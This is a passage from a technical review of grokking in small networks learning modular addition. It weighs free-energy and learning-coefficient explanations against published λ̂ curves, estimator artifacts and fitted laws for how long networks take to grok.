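Cullen and colleagues avoid this problem by treating the finite dataset as the whole population. In their theorem about memorizing solutions, the data source draws uniformly from a fixed set of examples. Memorizing and generalizing solutions can then both be minima and have coefficients. But n in the free-energy formula now counts repeated draws from the same 1,124 examples. More draws only increase the advantage of the solution with the lower λ, so there is still no switch. A larger dataset, by contrast, changes the loss function and with it the coefficients.

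Their theorem shows how. For a memorizing solution with a frozen first layer, it gives

λ = ½ p min(l, K)

where K is the number of hidden units and l is the number of independent directions that the hidden units' outputs can span on the training set. For a pair (a, b), a hidden unit computes (w_a + v_b)², which includes the product w_a v_b. No other pair has that product, so every training pair adds a direction and l is essentially the number of training pairs. The coefficient then grows by p/2 per example, or 26.5 at p = 53, until there are as many examples as hidden units. This supports the idea that the cost of memorizing grows with the data, though with a very different cost per example from the hackathon's.

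In the network with 1,024 hidden units, the memorizing coefficient stops growing at 1,024 examples. Beyond that, frozen features generally can't fit every example exactly. The main experiment has 1,124 examples, so it is past this point, and its memorizing coefficient is about 27,140. Cullen and colleagues add that if a generalizing solution effectively uses only K_eff distinct hidden units, its coefficient is ½K_eff(3p − 1). This is below 27,140 only if K_eff is at most 343, about a third of the units. The comparison is rough because the memorizing formula leaves out the first layer.

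Researchers also sample the training pairs without replacement, while Watanabe's theorem assumes independent draws. If they drew 1,124 pairs independently, they would get only about 926 different ones. With enough draws, the training set would include all 2,809 pairs, and a network that had memorized them would make no mistakes. Taken literally, the large-n limit in which λ decides between the solutions therefore leaves no unseen pairs to generalize to.

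The answers also contain no noise. Turning a squared-error loss into a likelihood requires choosing a noise variance σ², and noiseless answers don't determine its value. A smaller σ² increases the weight of errors relative to λ log n, much as more data does. A critical sample size therefore depends partly on the chosen σ².

### An uninformed early phase

The sign problem disappears if the early phase is a solution that has learned almost nothing. A network that gives equal probability to all 53 answers has a high loss and can have a very low λ. Learning addition from there lowers the loss and raises λ, which is the ordinary transition the formula allows. Chen and colleagues saw solutions with higher loss and lower λ come first in their training runs, where some of the early four-cornered solutions represented only two or three of the six inputs.

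We can estimate the critical sample size for modular addition. If the uninformed solution has λ = 0 and the constants match, the crossing satisfies

n log 53 = λ_gen log n

where λ_gen is the generalizing solution's coefficient. With λ_gen = 424, n is about 700, or 25% of the table. With λ_gen = 212, n is about 305, or 11%.

The left side is also the free energy that builds up in the memorizing region if each example adds log 53. The guessing network reaches this total because it fits every training example badly. In the memorizing region, some weights always fit perfectly, but they become about 53 times rarer with each example. Either way, the posterior should switch to generalizing at around the same n.

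But training accuracy is already at its maximum on the grokking plateau, so the network there isn't guessing. This version of the explanation seems to explain a sudden start to learning but not the memorizing that comes before grokking. It can still work if only the hidden layer is uninformed, because the output weights can then fit the training set by combining essentially random features. Cullen and colleagues model memorizing this way.

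### Rubin and colleagues' posterior

Rubin and colleagues calculated a posterior with this kind of transition, without using λ. For modular addition, they describe each hidden unit by how strongly it responds to each Fourier frequency of the two input numbers. If x is the squared strength of one frequency, the same for both inputs, their formula for minus the log-probability reduces to

S(x) = P (x − g x² + γx³/3)

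up to a constant. P is the prime and γ sets the size of an extra weight penalty. The coefficient g increases as the noise in training decreases, and it also depends on how much of the target the network has yet to learn.

The term x is the penalty for larger weights, and g x² is the gain from encoding the frequency. The gain is of higher order because a unit must respond to both input numbers to be useful for addition. For very small x, the penalty is larger than the gain, so x = 0 remains a minimum however large g becomes. A second minimum appears when g² exceeds γ, and it becomes as low as the first when g² = 4γ/3. The most probable state then jumps from zero to a large value of x, which makes the transition first-order.

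In a calculation with P = 401 and 1,000 hidden units, the two states began to coexist when the noise variance fell to about 0.227, and the uninformed state became negligible when it reached about 0.175. Over this range, the error in the network's average output fell by about 30%.

To get this result, Rubin and colleagues assume not only equilibrium but also a very wide network with very small output weights, so that the hidden units become independent of one another. They chose the extra penalty so that the frequencies would separate, though they report similar results from an approximate analysis of a more natural penalty. Most importantly, their training set for modular addition contains all P² pairs, so there are no unseen pairs and the calculation can't distinguish memorizing from generalizing. They produce the transition by lowering the noise while keeping the dataset fixed.

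The calculation does help explain why a network with an uninformed hidden layer generalizes badly. Before the transition, the network gives equal weight to (P − 1)² different functions of the two inputs, so it needs on the order of P² examples to learn addition, which is essentially the whole table. After the transition, the hidden units give more weight to the few functions that are useful for addition.

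They then turned to the cubic task to get a gap between training and test performance, training 50 networks for 7 million epochs on 600 examples with 150 inputs each. They induced the transition by reducing the number of hidden units from 2,800 to 700. New peaks appeared in the distribution of the hidden weights, and at 700 units the test loss fell sharply after a long delay. So the transition and delayed generalization can occur together in a network with a finite training set. But the sample size was still fixed, and the task wasn't modular addition.

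### The singular feature machine

*Grokking From Abstraction to Intelligence* builds a simplified model, the singular feature machine, in which complexity is easy to count. The model has a p × p grid of weights. Each weight connects one Fourier frequency of the first number with one of the second, and the output is a weighted sum of their products. A memorizing solution uses the whole grid, while a generalizing solution for addition needs only the p weights on the diagonal. Using half the number of nonzero weights as a stand-in for λ gives p²/2 for memorizing and p/2 for generalizing, or about 4,705 and 49 at p = 97.

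At every step, the model adjusts its weights to reduce the error and then sets any weight smaller than a threshold to zero. The paper reports a delayed rise in test accuracy as the number of nonzero weights drops sharply. It states that the sharp change comes from a sparsity penalty built into the model, and that the result proves nothing about networks trained by gradient descent. The stand-in for λ is in general only an upper bound, and the diagonal picture applies mainly to addition and subtraction.

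The explanation of the switch has a more basic problem. The paper assigns the two solutions the free energies

F_mem = β p² log n

F_gen = nε + β p log n

where β sets the strength of the penalty and ε is the loss that the generalizing solution has yet to remove. According to the paper, the term nε makes memorizing favourable at small n, and the logarithmic terms dominate as n increases. But n grows faster than log n, so the order is the reverse. With p = 97 and β = ε = 1, F_mem is about 65,000 at n = 1,000 and F_gen is about 1,700. At n = 200,000, they are about 115,000 and 201,000. The critical sample size in the paper, which is about 108,000 for these values, therefore marks a switch from generalizing to memorizing.

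The threshold for removing weights, √(2β log n / n), has the same problem. With β = 1, it falls from 0.30 at n = 100 to 0.04 at n = 10,000, although the paper describes it as rising as data accumulate. Increasing β would raise the threshold and could remove the memorizing weights, but this requires strengthening the penalty by hand.

The free-energy argument could allow a switch if ε shrinks while n stays fixed. The paper calls ε transient, and the diagonal solution can represent addition exactly, so training could reduce ε to zero. The formula would then give memorizing the lower value until ε fell below β(p² − p) log n / n. The switch would happen because training gradually improves the generalizing solution. The posterior for a fixed dataset already includes the fully trained version of that solution, so it has no such switch.

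Letting the number of weights counted in the memorizing penalty grow with n would also repair the model. A memorizing solution needs at most n nonzero weights to fit n examples exactly, so counting all p² weights makes the penalty too large when n is small. If the penalty is βn log n for memorizing and βp log n for an exact generalizing solution, the two are equal at n = p. For p = 97, the switch to generalizing would come at 97 examples, about 1% of the table.

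## Whether the coefficient jumps or declines gradually during training

The training set doesn't grow during a grokking run, so the run can't pass a critical sample size. The network could still move from one basin to another, or it could change gradually within a single basin. To find out which, researchers save the weights at intervals during training and estimate λ at each checkpoint.

Suppose a network fits its training data by step 1,000 and groks around step 10,000. If it moves between separate basins, λ̂ should stay near one value for most of the delay, fall within a few hundred steps as test accuracy rises, and level off at a lower value. Even this fall would take some steps, since training changes the weights a little at a time, but it would count as a jump because it is much shorter than the delay. If the network gradually simplifies one solution, λ̂ should decline over thousands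 of steps, and the decline needn't speed up when test accuracy rises. A run could also show both, with a sharp drop partway through a gradual decline.

### The published curves

Cullen and colleagues trained their quadratic network with 1,024 hidden units on addition modulo 53 for 100,000 epochs (passes through the training set), saving a checkpoint every 100 epochs. Their main plot averages runs from 100 random seeds. After the training loss falls sharply, λ̂ rises to a peak. It then declines while validation accuracy climbs steeply, and keeps declining after training and validation accuracy have levelled off, until it plateaus. Training accuracy hardly changes during the decline.

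The curve only partly matches what a jump between basins would produce. It ends on a plateau, but it falls there from a peak, with no earlier plateau where λ̂ stays at the memorizing solution's value.

Cullen and colleagues repeated the measurement with other values of p, hidden widths, weight decays and learning rates, and they report that λ̂ keeps the same relationship to generalization. Their baseline settings list a single random seed, so these plots appear to show individual runs. The peak in λ̂ was lower at larger learning rates. They suggest, without deriving it, that larger steps steer training away from sharp regions with a high λ.

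The hackathon team had made similar estimates in 2023 for networks learning modular addition. The team computed λ̂ from the training data alone, yet it closely followed the loss on unseen examples and reflected the switch from memorizing to generalizing. The curves looked similar from run to run.

In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) followed one training run of a much smaller network, with about 4,300 weights. The network also learned addition modulo 53 from 40% of the table, and they saved it every 250 steps for 25,000 steps. λ̂ rose at first and then declined smoothly through the rest of training.

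They were mainly interested in a different quantity, the effective number of features in the hidden layer. To measure it, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the hidden activity as a combination of a few patterns from a large dictionary. They calculated each pattern's share of the total activity and took the exponential of the entropy of these shares, so that four equally active patterns count as four features. The effective number of features fell sharply just as the network generalized.

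Since both measures come from the same run, neither averaging nor widely spaced checkpoints can easily explain why one fell sharply and the other smoothly. The run is therefore the clearest published case of a gradual decline. However, it is only one run, and the sampler used nβ = 2, whereas the theoretical rule gives 160. At nβ = 2, a λ̂ of 8 means the samples' average loss is 4 higher than the solution's, which is about the loss from guessing at random among 53 answers. Directions with a curvature well below 2.5 also contribute little to the estimate, so it could miss a jump mainly in flatter directions.

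Bereska and colleagues report a correlation of 0.908 between λ̂ and the number of features, but curves with different shapes can still be highly correlated. For example, a straight line and a step function that jumps halfway along the line have a correlation of 0.87.

Shirodkar and Narayanan lined up the curves of 30 transformers by the step at which each one grokked, using checkpoints 500 steps apart. λ̂ changed fourfold before test accuracy rose and by only about 2% during the rise. For transformers of the same width, the sampling noise in a single estimate was also about 2%, so the change during the rise may be only noise.

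Other quantities did change steeply in the same period. For example, the mean squared loss gradient along the direction in which the hidden activity varied least changed by a factor of about 220. Part of this may reflect smaller gradients overall as the network improved. Still, the period was long enough to contain a large change, and λ̂ didn't show one, possibly because of the strong spring in their sampler.

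| Study | Checkpoint spacing | Runs | λ̂ during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cullen and colleagues | about 900 steps | average of 100 | rises to a peak, then falls during and after the rise in accuracy |
| Bereska and colleagues | 250 steps | 1 | rises, then declines smoothly |
| Shirodkar and Narayanan | 500 steps | 30, aligned | changes fourfold before the rise in accuracy, then hardly at all |

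### Timing relative to test accuracy

In Cullen and colleagues' average, λ̂ peaks before the network generalizes and keeps falling after accuracy stops rising. Bereska and colleagues also describe the sharp drop in features as following the smoother decline in λ̂. They place the drop at epoch 60. At about nine steps per epoch, epoch 60 would be step 540, only two checkpoints into the run, so the number more likely refers to the 60th checkpoint, at step 15,000.

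An answer counts as wrong until the right option has the highest score, so the loss on unseen examples can start to fall well before accuracy rises, as the right answers gain probability. Both Cullen and colleagues and the hackathon team found that λ̂ follows this loss. A decline in λ̂ before accuracy rises may therefore only reflect an improvement that has already begun, and doesn't establish that λ̂ predicts grokking.

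In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) trained 20 networks with one hidden layer on addition modulo 31 and plotted each run separately. Between updates 4,500 and 12,000, every network kept perfect training accuracy and its training loss varied by less than 8%, while its accuracy on unseen pairs rose from zero to over 90%.

They also fitted a new output layer to each network's hidden features at different points in training, using only the training pairs. These new layers reached 90% accuracy on unseen pairs more than 3,000 updates before the networks' own output layers did. Over the whole period, the share of the variation in hidden activity that depended only on a + b rose from about 0.02 to 0.12.

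So the hidden layer had become useful for addition long before the network's answers improved. A gradual decline in λ̂ that starts before accuracy rises could reflect the same process. But the example isn't typical of grokking experiments, because Kumar and Sankaranarayanan used an optimizer whose steps, apart from weight decay, have a fixed length no matter how small the gradient is. This keeps the weights moving while the loss is flat.

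### λ̂ and the Hessian trace

Cullen and colleagues also tracked the trace of the Hessian, a more traditional measure of sharpness. The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and its trace is the sum of the curvatures in all directions. The model has 162,816 weights, so the full matrix is too large to compute. Instead, they estimated the trace by averaging vᵀHv over 100 random vectors v with entries of +1 or −1. The expected value of vᵀHv equals the trace, and automatic differentiation can compute Hv without the full matrix.

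The trace and λ̂ moved together until accuracy levelled off, peaking before the network generalized and then falling. After that, λ̂ kept falling to its plateau while the trace began to rise. Cullen and colleagues suggest that weight decay is still simplifying the network at this stage, while the directions that still matter get steeper.

The formula for a quadratic bowl shows how this can happen. At their sampler settings, a direction with curvature h adds h to the trace and

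½ × 6h / (6h + 1)

to λ̂. Take 100 directions with a curvature of 1. The trace is 100 and λ̂ is about 43. If half of the directions then become flat and the other half steepen to a curvature of 4, the trace doubles to 200 but λ̂ falls to 24. A very steep direction adds a great deal to the trace but never more than ½ to λ̂.

The same formula could explain the earlier agreement in a less interesting way. When the curvatures are well below 1/6, a direction with curvature h adds about 3h to λ̂, so λ̂ is about three times the trace. Chains that are too short to settle have a similar effect. The fall in λ̂ as accuracy rises might therefore reflect only a fall in total curvature.

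Repeating the estimates with different values of nβ would help check this. λ̂ should grow in proportion to nβ if it measures only total curvature, but should hardly depend on nβ if it is close to the true coefficient. The later divergence is better evidence that λ̂ provides information that the trace doesn't, since total curvature can't rise and fall at the same time.

### Averaging over seeds

An average of λ̂ over several runs can look gradual even if λ̂ jumps in every run. Suppose that in each of five runs, λ̂ drops instantly from 100 to 40 and test accuracy jumps from 2% to 100% at the same moment. The runs grok at epochs 10,000, 20,000, 30,000, 40,000 and 50,000.

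| Epoch | Runs that have grokked | Average λ̂ | Standard deviation of λ̂ | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 2% |
| 15,000 | 1 | 88 | 24 | 22% |
| 25,000 | 2 | 76 | 29 | 41% |
| 35,000 | 3 | 64 | 29 | 61% |
| 45,000 | 4 | 52 | 24 | 80% |
| 55,000 | 5 | 40 | 0 | 100% |

The average λ̂ across runs declines steadily over 40,000 epochs, although no run ever has a λ̂ between 40 and 100. Averaging over 100 seeds would smooth out the small steps in the curve.

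The effect is substantial when grokking times vary by realistic amounts. Shirodkar and Narayanan's transformers grokked at step 6,000 on average, with a standard deviation of 600. If λ̂ had jumped instantly in every run and the grokking times followed a normal distribution, an ordinary average would have taken about 1,500 steps, a quarter of the delay, to get from 10% to 90% of the way down. Shirodkar and Narayanan avoided this problem by lining up the runs by grokking step, which keeps a jump at the moment of grokking sharp in the average.

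The spread between runs can also help distinguish jumps from gradual declines. In the example, the standard deviation reaches about half the total fall when about half the runs have grokked. Runs that decline gradually from different starting times also spread apart, but by less. Cullen and colleagues plot a band of one standard deviation around their average, so readers can compare its width with the size of the fall.

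But averaging can't explain everything in Cullen and colleagues' curve. In the table, each value of average λ̂ goes with one value of average accuracy, because both depend only on how many runs have grokked. If every run's λ̂ changed only in a jump at the moment of grokking, average λ̂ would stop falling once average accuracy reached its maximum. In their results, it kept falling after that, and it had begun to fall from its peak before the networks generalized. At least part of the change must therefore happen outside the moment of grokking.

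This rules out the simplest version of the basin account, in which the coefficient changes only once, in a jump at grokking. In each run, the coefficient could still jump at grokking and then decline slowly. It could also jump a second time, at a delay after grokking that differs between runs, and the average would still have a smooth tail.

### Checkpoint spacing and logarithmic axes

Widely spaced checkpoints usually make a gradual decline in the coefficient look like a jump. If checkpoints are 500 steps apart, a decline that takes 50 steps and one that takes 400 can both appear as a high value followed by a low one.

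On sparse parity, Shirodkar and Narayanan tracked the smallest singular value of the hidden activity, which reaches zero when the hidden layer stops using one of its dimensions. With 25,000 training examples, this value fell by more than five orders of magnitude within 200 steps of grokking. Their checkpoints were normally 2,000 steps apart, but even with checkpoints every 50 steps, most of the fall happened between two consecutive checkpoints.

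On modular addition, their transformers had only about 12 checkpoints before they grokked, and the rise in accuracy may have covered just a few more. That is enough to detect a large drop in λ̂ that persists at later checkpoints, but not to determine whether the drop was sudden or gradual.

A logarithmic time axis compresses late changes, which matters for grokking because the switch to generalizing comes late. If λ̂ declines steadily from epoch 30,000 to epoch 60,000 of a 100,000-epoch run, the decline takes up 30% of the width of a linear axis. On a logarithmic axis that starts at epoch 1, it takes up 6% and looks like a step.

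A logarithmic axis for λ̂ itself shows relative changes, so a fall from 10 to 5 looks much larger than a fall from 1,000 to 900. It also can't show estimates of zero or below, which occur early in training.

### Estimates away from a minimum

Early in training, a checkpoint is often on a slope instead of at a minimum. The sampler then drifts to weights with lower loss, which can make λ̂ negative.

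Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, calculates the effect for a loss that is exactly linear, with gradient g and no curvature. In terms of the sampler settings nβ and γ, the result is

λ̂ = −(nβ)² |g|² / γ

λ describes a minimum, and there is none here, so the value depends only on the steepness of the slope and the sampler's settings. The factor multiplying |g|² is 180 at Cullen and colleagues' settings, about 22 at Shirodkar and Narayanan's, and 0.8 at Bereska and colleagues'. A gradient of length 0.5 would lower the three estimates by 45, 5.6 and 0.2, respectively. Curvature along the gradient makes this error smaller.

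Part of the rise in λ̂ at the start of training may be an estimation error. Large gradients make λ̂ too low, and gradients shrink as a network fits its training data, so λ̂ rises even if the degeneracy of the nearby solutions hasn't changed. Shirodkar and Narayanan's fourfold change before grokking could include the same effect. The decline after the peak is more trustworthy, because the error could contribute to it only if gradients grew again while the network learned to generalize.

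Cai compared estimators of the coefficient on five networks learning to classify handwritten digits. The usual estimate was −3,161 after the first epoch and didn't become positive until the ninth. Cai also tried two other reference losses in place of the loss at the checkpoint: the lowest loss among the samples, and the lowest loss among the samples around the final network.

A different approach avoids the reference loss by using the variance of the sampled losses:

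λ̂ = (nβ)² × variance of the loss

This works because the gamma distribution of excess losses near a solution has variance λ/(nβ)². On a linear slope, however, the estimate is (nβ)²|g|²/γ, an error of the same size as before but positive. The estimate also includes batch noise if each loss is computed on a small batch of examples. Cai corrected for this by evaluating each set of sampled weights on several batches and subtracting the variance due to the batches.

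| Estimate | Epoch 1 | Epoch 40 | Epoch 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual method | −3,161 | 253 | 373 |
| Lowest sampled loss as reference | 235 | 117 | 91 |
| Lowest sampled loss of the final network as reference | 4,323 | 503 | 91 |
| Variance, uncorrected | 3,084 | 801 | 559 |
| Variance, corrected for batch noise | 1,385 | 180 | 228 |

For the same networks, one estimate rose throughout training, three fell throughout, and one fell and then rose. The corrected variance reached its lowest point between epochs 37 and 49 in all five networks. This turning point was not visible in the uncorrected variance because batch noise made up 77.5% of it at epoch 40.

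The change in uncorrected variance also depended on the width of the sampled neighbourhood. Between epochs 40 and 100, the variance fell by 346 with the narrowest neighbourhood but rose by 76 with a neighbourhood eight times as wide.

These numbers show that the shape of a λ̂ curve can depend on the method, but not that the curves for modular addition are wrong, because these networks didn't grok. Cai leaves grokking to future work. Calculating both the usual estimate and the variance at each checkpoint is a useful check. On a slope their errors have opposite signs, so a large gap between them suggests that the checkpoint isn't close to a minimum. Some difference is normal even at a minimum, because the spring affects the two estimates differently.

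The hackathon team handled slopes by letting the sampler move only at right angles to the gradient at the checkpoint. This would remove the error completely for a linear loss, but in a real network the gradient changes direction as the weights move. The team described its estimates during training as ad hoc and very sensitive to the settings, with no exact theoretical value to compare them to.

A wide neighbourhood could also hide a real jump. Bereska and colleagues' spring has γ = 5, so where the loss is nearly flat, the sampler typically moves each weight by about 1/√5, or 0.45. Across thousands of weights, this may take the samples well outside the basin. The estimate would then partly describe the surrounding region and could start to change before the network had moved to another basin.

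### The missing single-run plots

The published curves fit a gradual decline better than a single jump at grokking. λ̂ falls smoothly in the one run that Bereska and colleagues followed, and in Cullen and colleagues' average it falls both before and after the main rise in accuracy. No study reports λ̂ staying on one plateau through the delay and then dropping to another. A smaller jump within the decline is still possible, and the sampler settings could have smoothed one out.

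To look for such a jump, researchers would need to plot λ̂ for many individual runs, as Kumar and Sankaranarayanan did for features, with linear axes and the runs aligned by grokking step. Around the rise in accuracy, checkpoints should be close enough together that many fall within the rise. Each plot should include the gradient norm and any negative estimates. Repeating the estimates with several values of nβ and γ would show whether the shape of the curve depends on the sampler's settings.

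Answering part of this question requires no new training. Cullen and colleagues' code repository has a file for each run with its losses, accuracies and λ̂ estimates over time. Lining up those curves would show whether the drop in λ̂ at grokking happens within 100 epochs, which is the interval between checkpoints, or takes longer.

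## Whether the free-energy gap predicts when grokking happens

Even a sharp fall in λ̂ at grokking would show only that the network had reached a solution with higher posterior probability. It wouldn't explain why one network takes 5,000 steps to get there and another takes 50,000.

### Sample size and training time

The training set is fixed during a run, so the free-energy gap between the memorizing and generalizing regions is the same at step 1,000 as at step 100,000. The gap alone therefore can't determine when the network moves from one to the other. Similarly, graphite has a lower free energy than diamond at room temperature and pressure, but diamond turns into graphite too slowly to observe. The Bayesian antecedent hypothesis doesn't predict the timing either, because it only links a transition in training to one at some sample size.

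The usual way to connect the two is to treat training as sampling. Gradient descent on small batches is noisy, since each batch gives a slightly different gradient. With a constant learning rate the weights never quite settle, and Cullen and colleagues note that a tempered posterior can often approximate their behavior. It is proportional to

φ(w) exp(−nβL_n(w))

Here β is an inverse temperature, as in the sampling used to estimate λ. Levine notes that the distribution is the prior at β = 0. At β = 1, it is the ordinary posterior.

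The learning rate η and batch size B act as a temperature. In the simplest case, one example's gradient has the same variance s² in every direction, and the long-run distribution is proportional to exp(−L/T) with

T = ηs²/(2B)

Apart from the prior, the ordinary posterior has temperature T = 1/n. Cullen and colleagues trained on 1,124 examples with a learning rate of 0.0001 and batches of 128. With these settings, plain gradient descent has the same temperature as the posterior only if s² is about 2,300. Gradients are small once a network fits its training examples, so training probably has a much lower temperature than the posterior. If s² = 1, a difference of 0.00001 in training loss between two basins would shift their log-odds by 26 in training, compared with 0.01 in the posterior.

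The approximation has other weaknesses. According to *Almost Bayesian* (2025), the usual model of gradient noise requires quadratic minima, which excludes the degenerate minima that singular learning theory is about. The noise also disappears wherever the network fits every example exactly, because each example's gradient is then zero. Most importantly, the tempered posterior describes where the weights end up after a very long time. A network on the grokking plateau hasn't got there yet, and we want to predict how long the delay lasts.

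Grokking doesn't require batch noise. In *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, Kataria (2026) trained hundreds of networks on all their training examples at every step, and 297 of them grokked.

*Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) connects degeneracy to training time more directly by studying noisy gradient descent near zero loss on a fixed dataset. The zero-loss weights form pieces of different dimensions, and the noise pushes the weights from lower-dimensional pieces towards higher-dimensional ones. This push becomes extremely strong near the higher-dimensional pieces. A network could therefore drift towards more degenerate solutions without any change in n. But the mechanism requires noise, and it applies to movement within a connected set of minima, so it fits gradual simplification better than a jump between separate basins.

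### Why the height of the barrier matters

Reaction-rate theory does predict waiting times. Suppose a system has to cross a barrier to get from a memorizing state to a generalizing one. The average wait is roughly

τ ≈ τ₀ exp(F_barrier − F_mem)

where τ₀ is a basic timescale and the free energies already include the temperature. The free energy of the generalizing state doesn't appear. *Overcoming Barriers* (2025) explains that escape means crossing the top for the first time, so the landscape beyond it shouldn't affect the rate.

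If the barrier is 10 units above the memorizing state, the wait is about 22,000τ₀, whether the generalizing state is 5 or 500 units below the memorizing one. The free-energy difference between the two states determines the ratio of the forward and backward rates. With a drop of 5, the rate of crossing to the generalizing state is about 150 times the rate of return.

The free-energy gap between the end states can still help predict the delay if it is related to the barrier. Chemists often find that, within a family of similar reactions, those that release more energy have lower barriers. If networks trained from different seeds followed the same pattern, a larger drop in free energy would go with a shorter delay, but someone would have to establish this empirically.

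In *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, Ersoy and Wiesner (2026) tested the theory with a barrier they could calculate. They used three-layer linear networks with 170 weights, on a task with two features to learn. A strong penalty on large weights made a network keep only one feature. They then reduced the penalty until learning both features was better, though a barrier still separated the two states. The trapped network took about 5,500 epochs to escape, compared with about 10 for a network starting from random weights.

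They next measured escape times at five learning rates, with 50 seeds at each. If noise drives the escape, the logarithm of the waiting time should rise linearly with B/η, and it did, with an R² of 0.991. This fit is less decisive than it looks, because smaller steps slow any process. Even if there were no barrier and the waiting time were proportional to 1/η, a straight-line fit over the same five learning rates would have an R² of about 0.91.

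The fitted barrier was also about 50 times too high, at 0.15 instead of 0.003. Ersoy and Wiesner attribute this to the curvature of the landscape in the other directions. But in the rate formula they use, curvature changes τ₀ and not the slope, so it can't explain the discrepancy. The problem may be their temperature scale, which they estimated from the total gradient noise over all 170 weights. If the noise in the escape direction is much smaller than that total, the fitted barrier comes out too high.

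So noise probably does free these networks from a trap, but Ersoy and Wiesner deliberately put them in it. Nobody has measured such a barrier for ordinary grokking on modular arithmetic, and Zhang and colleagues' sampling found no entropy barrier. *Feature Lottery?* (Yang, 2026) attributes the escape from the plateau on arithmetic modulo 97 to the steady drift from weight decay. The escape time scaled as the weight decay to the power −1.23, and none of three networks without weight decay escaped.

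### Lakkapragada's reaction-rate test

Only Lakkapragada has directly tested whether the free-energy gap predicts the delay in grokking. Of his 500 modular-addition networks, 168 grokked. For these, he estimated λ before and after grokking and compared the change in free energy with the logarithm of the delay.

Let i be a step at which the network has only memorized and j a step at which it has grokked. Lakkapragada writes the delay as r = j − i and the free-energy change as ΔF = F_i − F_j, and proposes that

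r ∝ exp(β_eff ΔF)

where β_eff is an effective inverse temperature that depends on settings such as the learning rate and batch size.

The signs don't agree. He states that ΔF is negative, but if grokking lowers the free energy, F_i − F_j is positive. The formula also implies that log r rises with ΔF if β_eff is positive, but he found a negative slope and calls it consistent with the hypothesis. Whether the slope supports the hypothesis depends on which difference he plotted.

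| Quantity plotted | Meaning of a negative slope |
|---|---|
| F_i − F_j, as he defines it | networks with larger drops grok sooner |
| F_j − F_i, which is negative as he states | networks with larger drops grok later |

The first reading agrees with the formula if ΔF is negative. The second agrees with his verbal explanation that the delay is exponential in the drop in free energy. The two hypotheses make opposite predictions, yet a negative slope supports either one, depending on the sign convention for ΔF.

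The relationship was weak in any case. Lakkapragada calls the R² low and gives no number for it in the text. Some of the weakness could come from the measurements. With 1,124 examples, the free-energy drop is

1,124 × (drop in training loss) + 7.0 × (drop in λ̂)

so an error of 10 in λ̂ becomes an error of 70 in free energy. If half the variation in ΔF between networks is estimation error, the R² is half what it would be with exact values. The delays are imprecise too, because he saved only 100 equally spaced checkpoints per run. A short delay might be one or two checkpoints long, and that difference alone changes log r by 0.7.

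Leaving out the 332 networks that didn't grok is another problem, because some of them might have grokked with more training. The sample is therefore probably missing many of the longest delays, which tends to flatten the slope. Kataria also analyzed his runs with a survival model, which treats networks that hadn't grokked by the end of training as having delays of at least that length. The same method would suit Lakkapragada's data.

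Free energy is the logarithm of a probability, so if training behaved like a reaction at the posterior's temperature, β_eff would have a magnitude of about 1. Two networks whose drops in λ̂ differed by 10 would then have delays that differed by a factor of about 10³⁰. With 100 checkpoints, the longest measurable delay is about 100 times the shortest, so β_eff can be at most about 0.07 to fit such a pair. β_eff therefore has to be fitted, and the theory gives no way to predict it.

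Lakkapragada repeated the test on the toy model of superposition, training 60 networks for 4,500 steps. These networks go through several transitions in one run. He smoothed the training loss over about 10 steps and counted a transition wherever the loss fell by at least 10% of its total decrease. This time the slope was positive, but a simpler detection method without smoothing gave a negative slope. The transition times also fell into three clusters, which he thinks may come partly from the detection method. He judged the experiment inconclusive and lists how to estimate the barrier itself as an open problem.

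### The severity of grokking and the learning rate

Cullen and colleagues took a different approach and varied the learning rate. They define the severity of grokking as the average gap between training and validation accuracy over the whole run:

severity = (1/T) Σ |training accuracy − validation accuracy|

The sum is over all T epochs. A run whose final validation accuracy is below 95% gets a severity of zero.

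In a run of 100,000 epochs, a network that fits its training data immediately, stays at 2% validation accuracy until epoch 20,000 and then jumps to 100% has a severity of 0.98 × 0.2, or about 0.20. If it groks at epoch 50,000 instead, the severity is 0.49. The measure also depends on when training stops, since extending the run to 200,000 epochs would halve the severity for the network that groks at epoch 20,000. A network that never generalizes gets the same score as one that generalizes immediately.

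Grokking severity and the peak in λ̂ both fell sharply as the learning rate rose. Cullen and colleagues suggest that a network should spend less time memorizing if larger steps keep it out of regions with a high λ, but they call this link interpretive.

The learning rate could cause both the lower peak and the shorter delay, so the correlation doesn't show that the lower peak shortens the delay. Larger steps cover more distance per epoch, so a network following the same path would grok earlier and have a lower severity. It would also pass its peak in λ̂ more quickly, so checkpoints 100 epochs apart would be more likely to miss the top.

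Lower peaks go with shorter delays, which is hard to reconcile with a simple free-energy account. If the final λ̂ is about the same at every learning rate, a lower peak means a smaller drop, so smaller drops go with shorter delays. In Lakkapragada's data, by contrast, larger drops go with shorter delays under the first reading of the slope. Treating the peak as the top of a barrier would fit the shorter delays, but the top of a barrier is a saddle, and λ̂ is meaningful only near a minimum.

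Comparing networks trained at the same learning rate would remove the most obvious common cause. Cullen and colleagues could check whether seeds with a higher peak took longer to grok, because they trained 100 seeds at their standard settings.

### Fitted laws for the delay

Kataria looked for a formula for the timing without using free energy. He trained networks with two hidden layers on addition modulo 113 and division modulo 97, in 384 combinations of width H, training fraction D, learning rate η and weight decay ω. Of these, 356 runs finished and 297 grokked within 150,000 steps. The best fit for the step at which test accuracy passed 95% was

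T_grok ∝ H^(−0.27) D^(−2.04) η^(−0.50) ω^(−0.64)

with an R² of 0.73. Doubling the training fraction therefore makes a network grok about four times as early, while doubling the width makes it only 1.2 times as early. When Kataria left out one value of a setting and predicted its runs from the others, the typical error was a factor of about 1.4 to 1.6.

The formula predicts the time from the start of training to generalization, which includes the time taken to memorize. This matters most for the runs trained on 97% of the table, where there may be hardly any delay between memorizing and generalizing. The exponent for D is fairly stable, though. It was −1.95 for addition and −2.12 for division, and it stayed between −1.88 and −2.15 when Kataria changed the accuracy that counts as grokking.

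Other researchers have derived timing laws from the shrinking of the weights. Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, solves a linear model in which some directions in weight space leave the training predictions unchanged. Only weight decay moves the weights along these directions, and the timescale is

(1 − μ)/(ηω)

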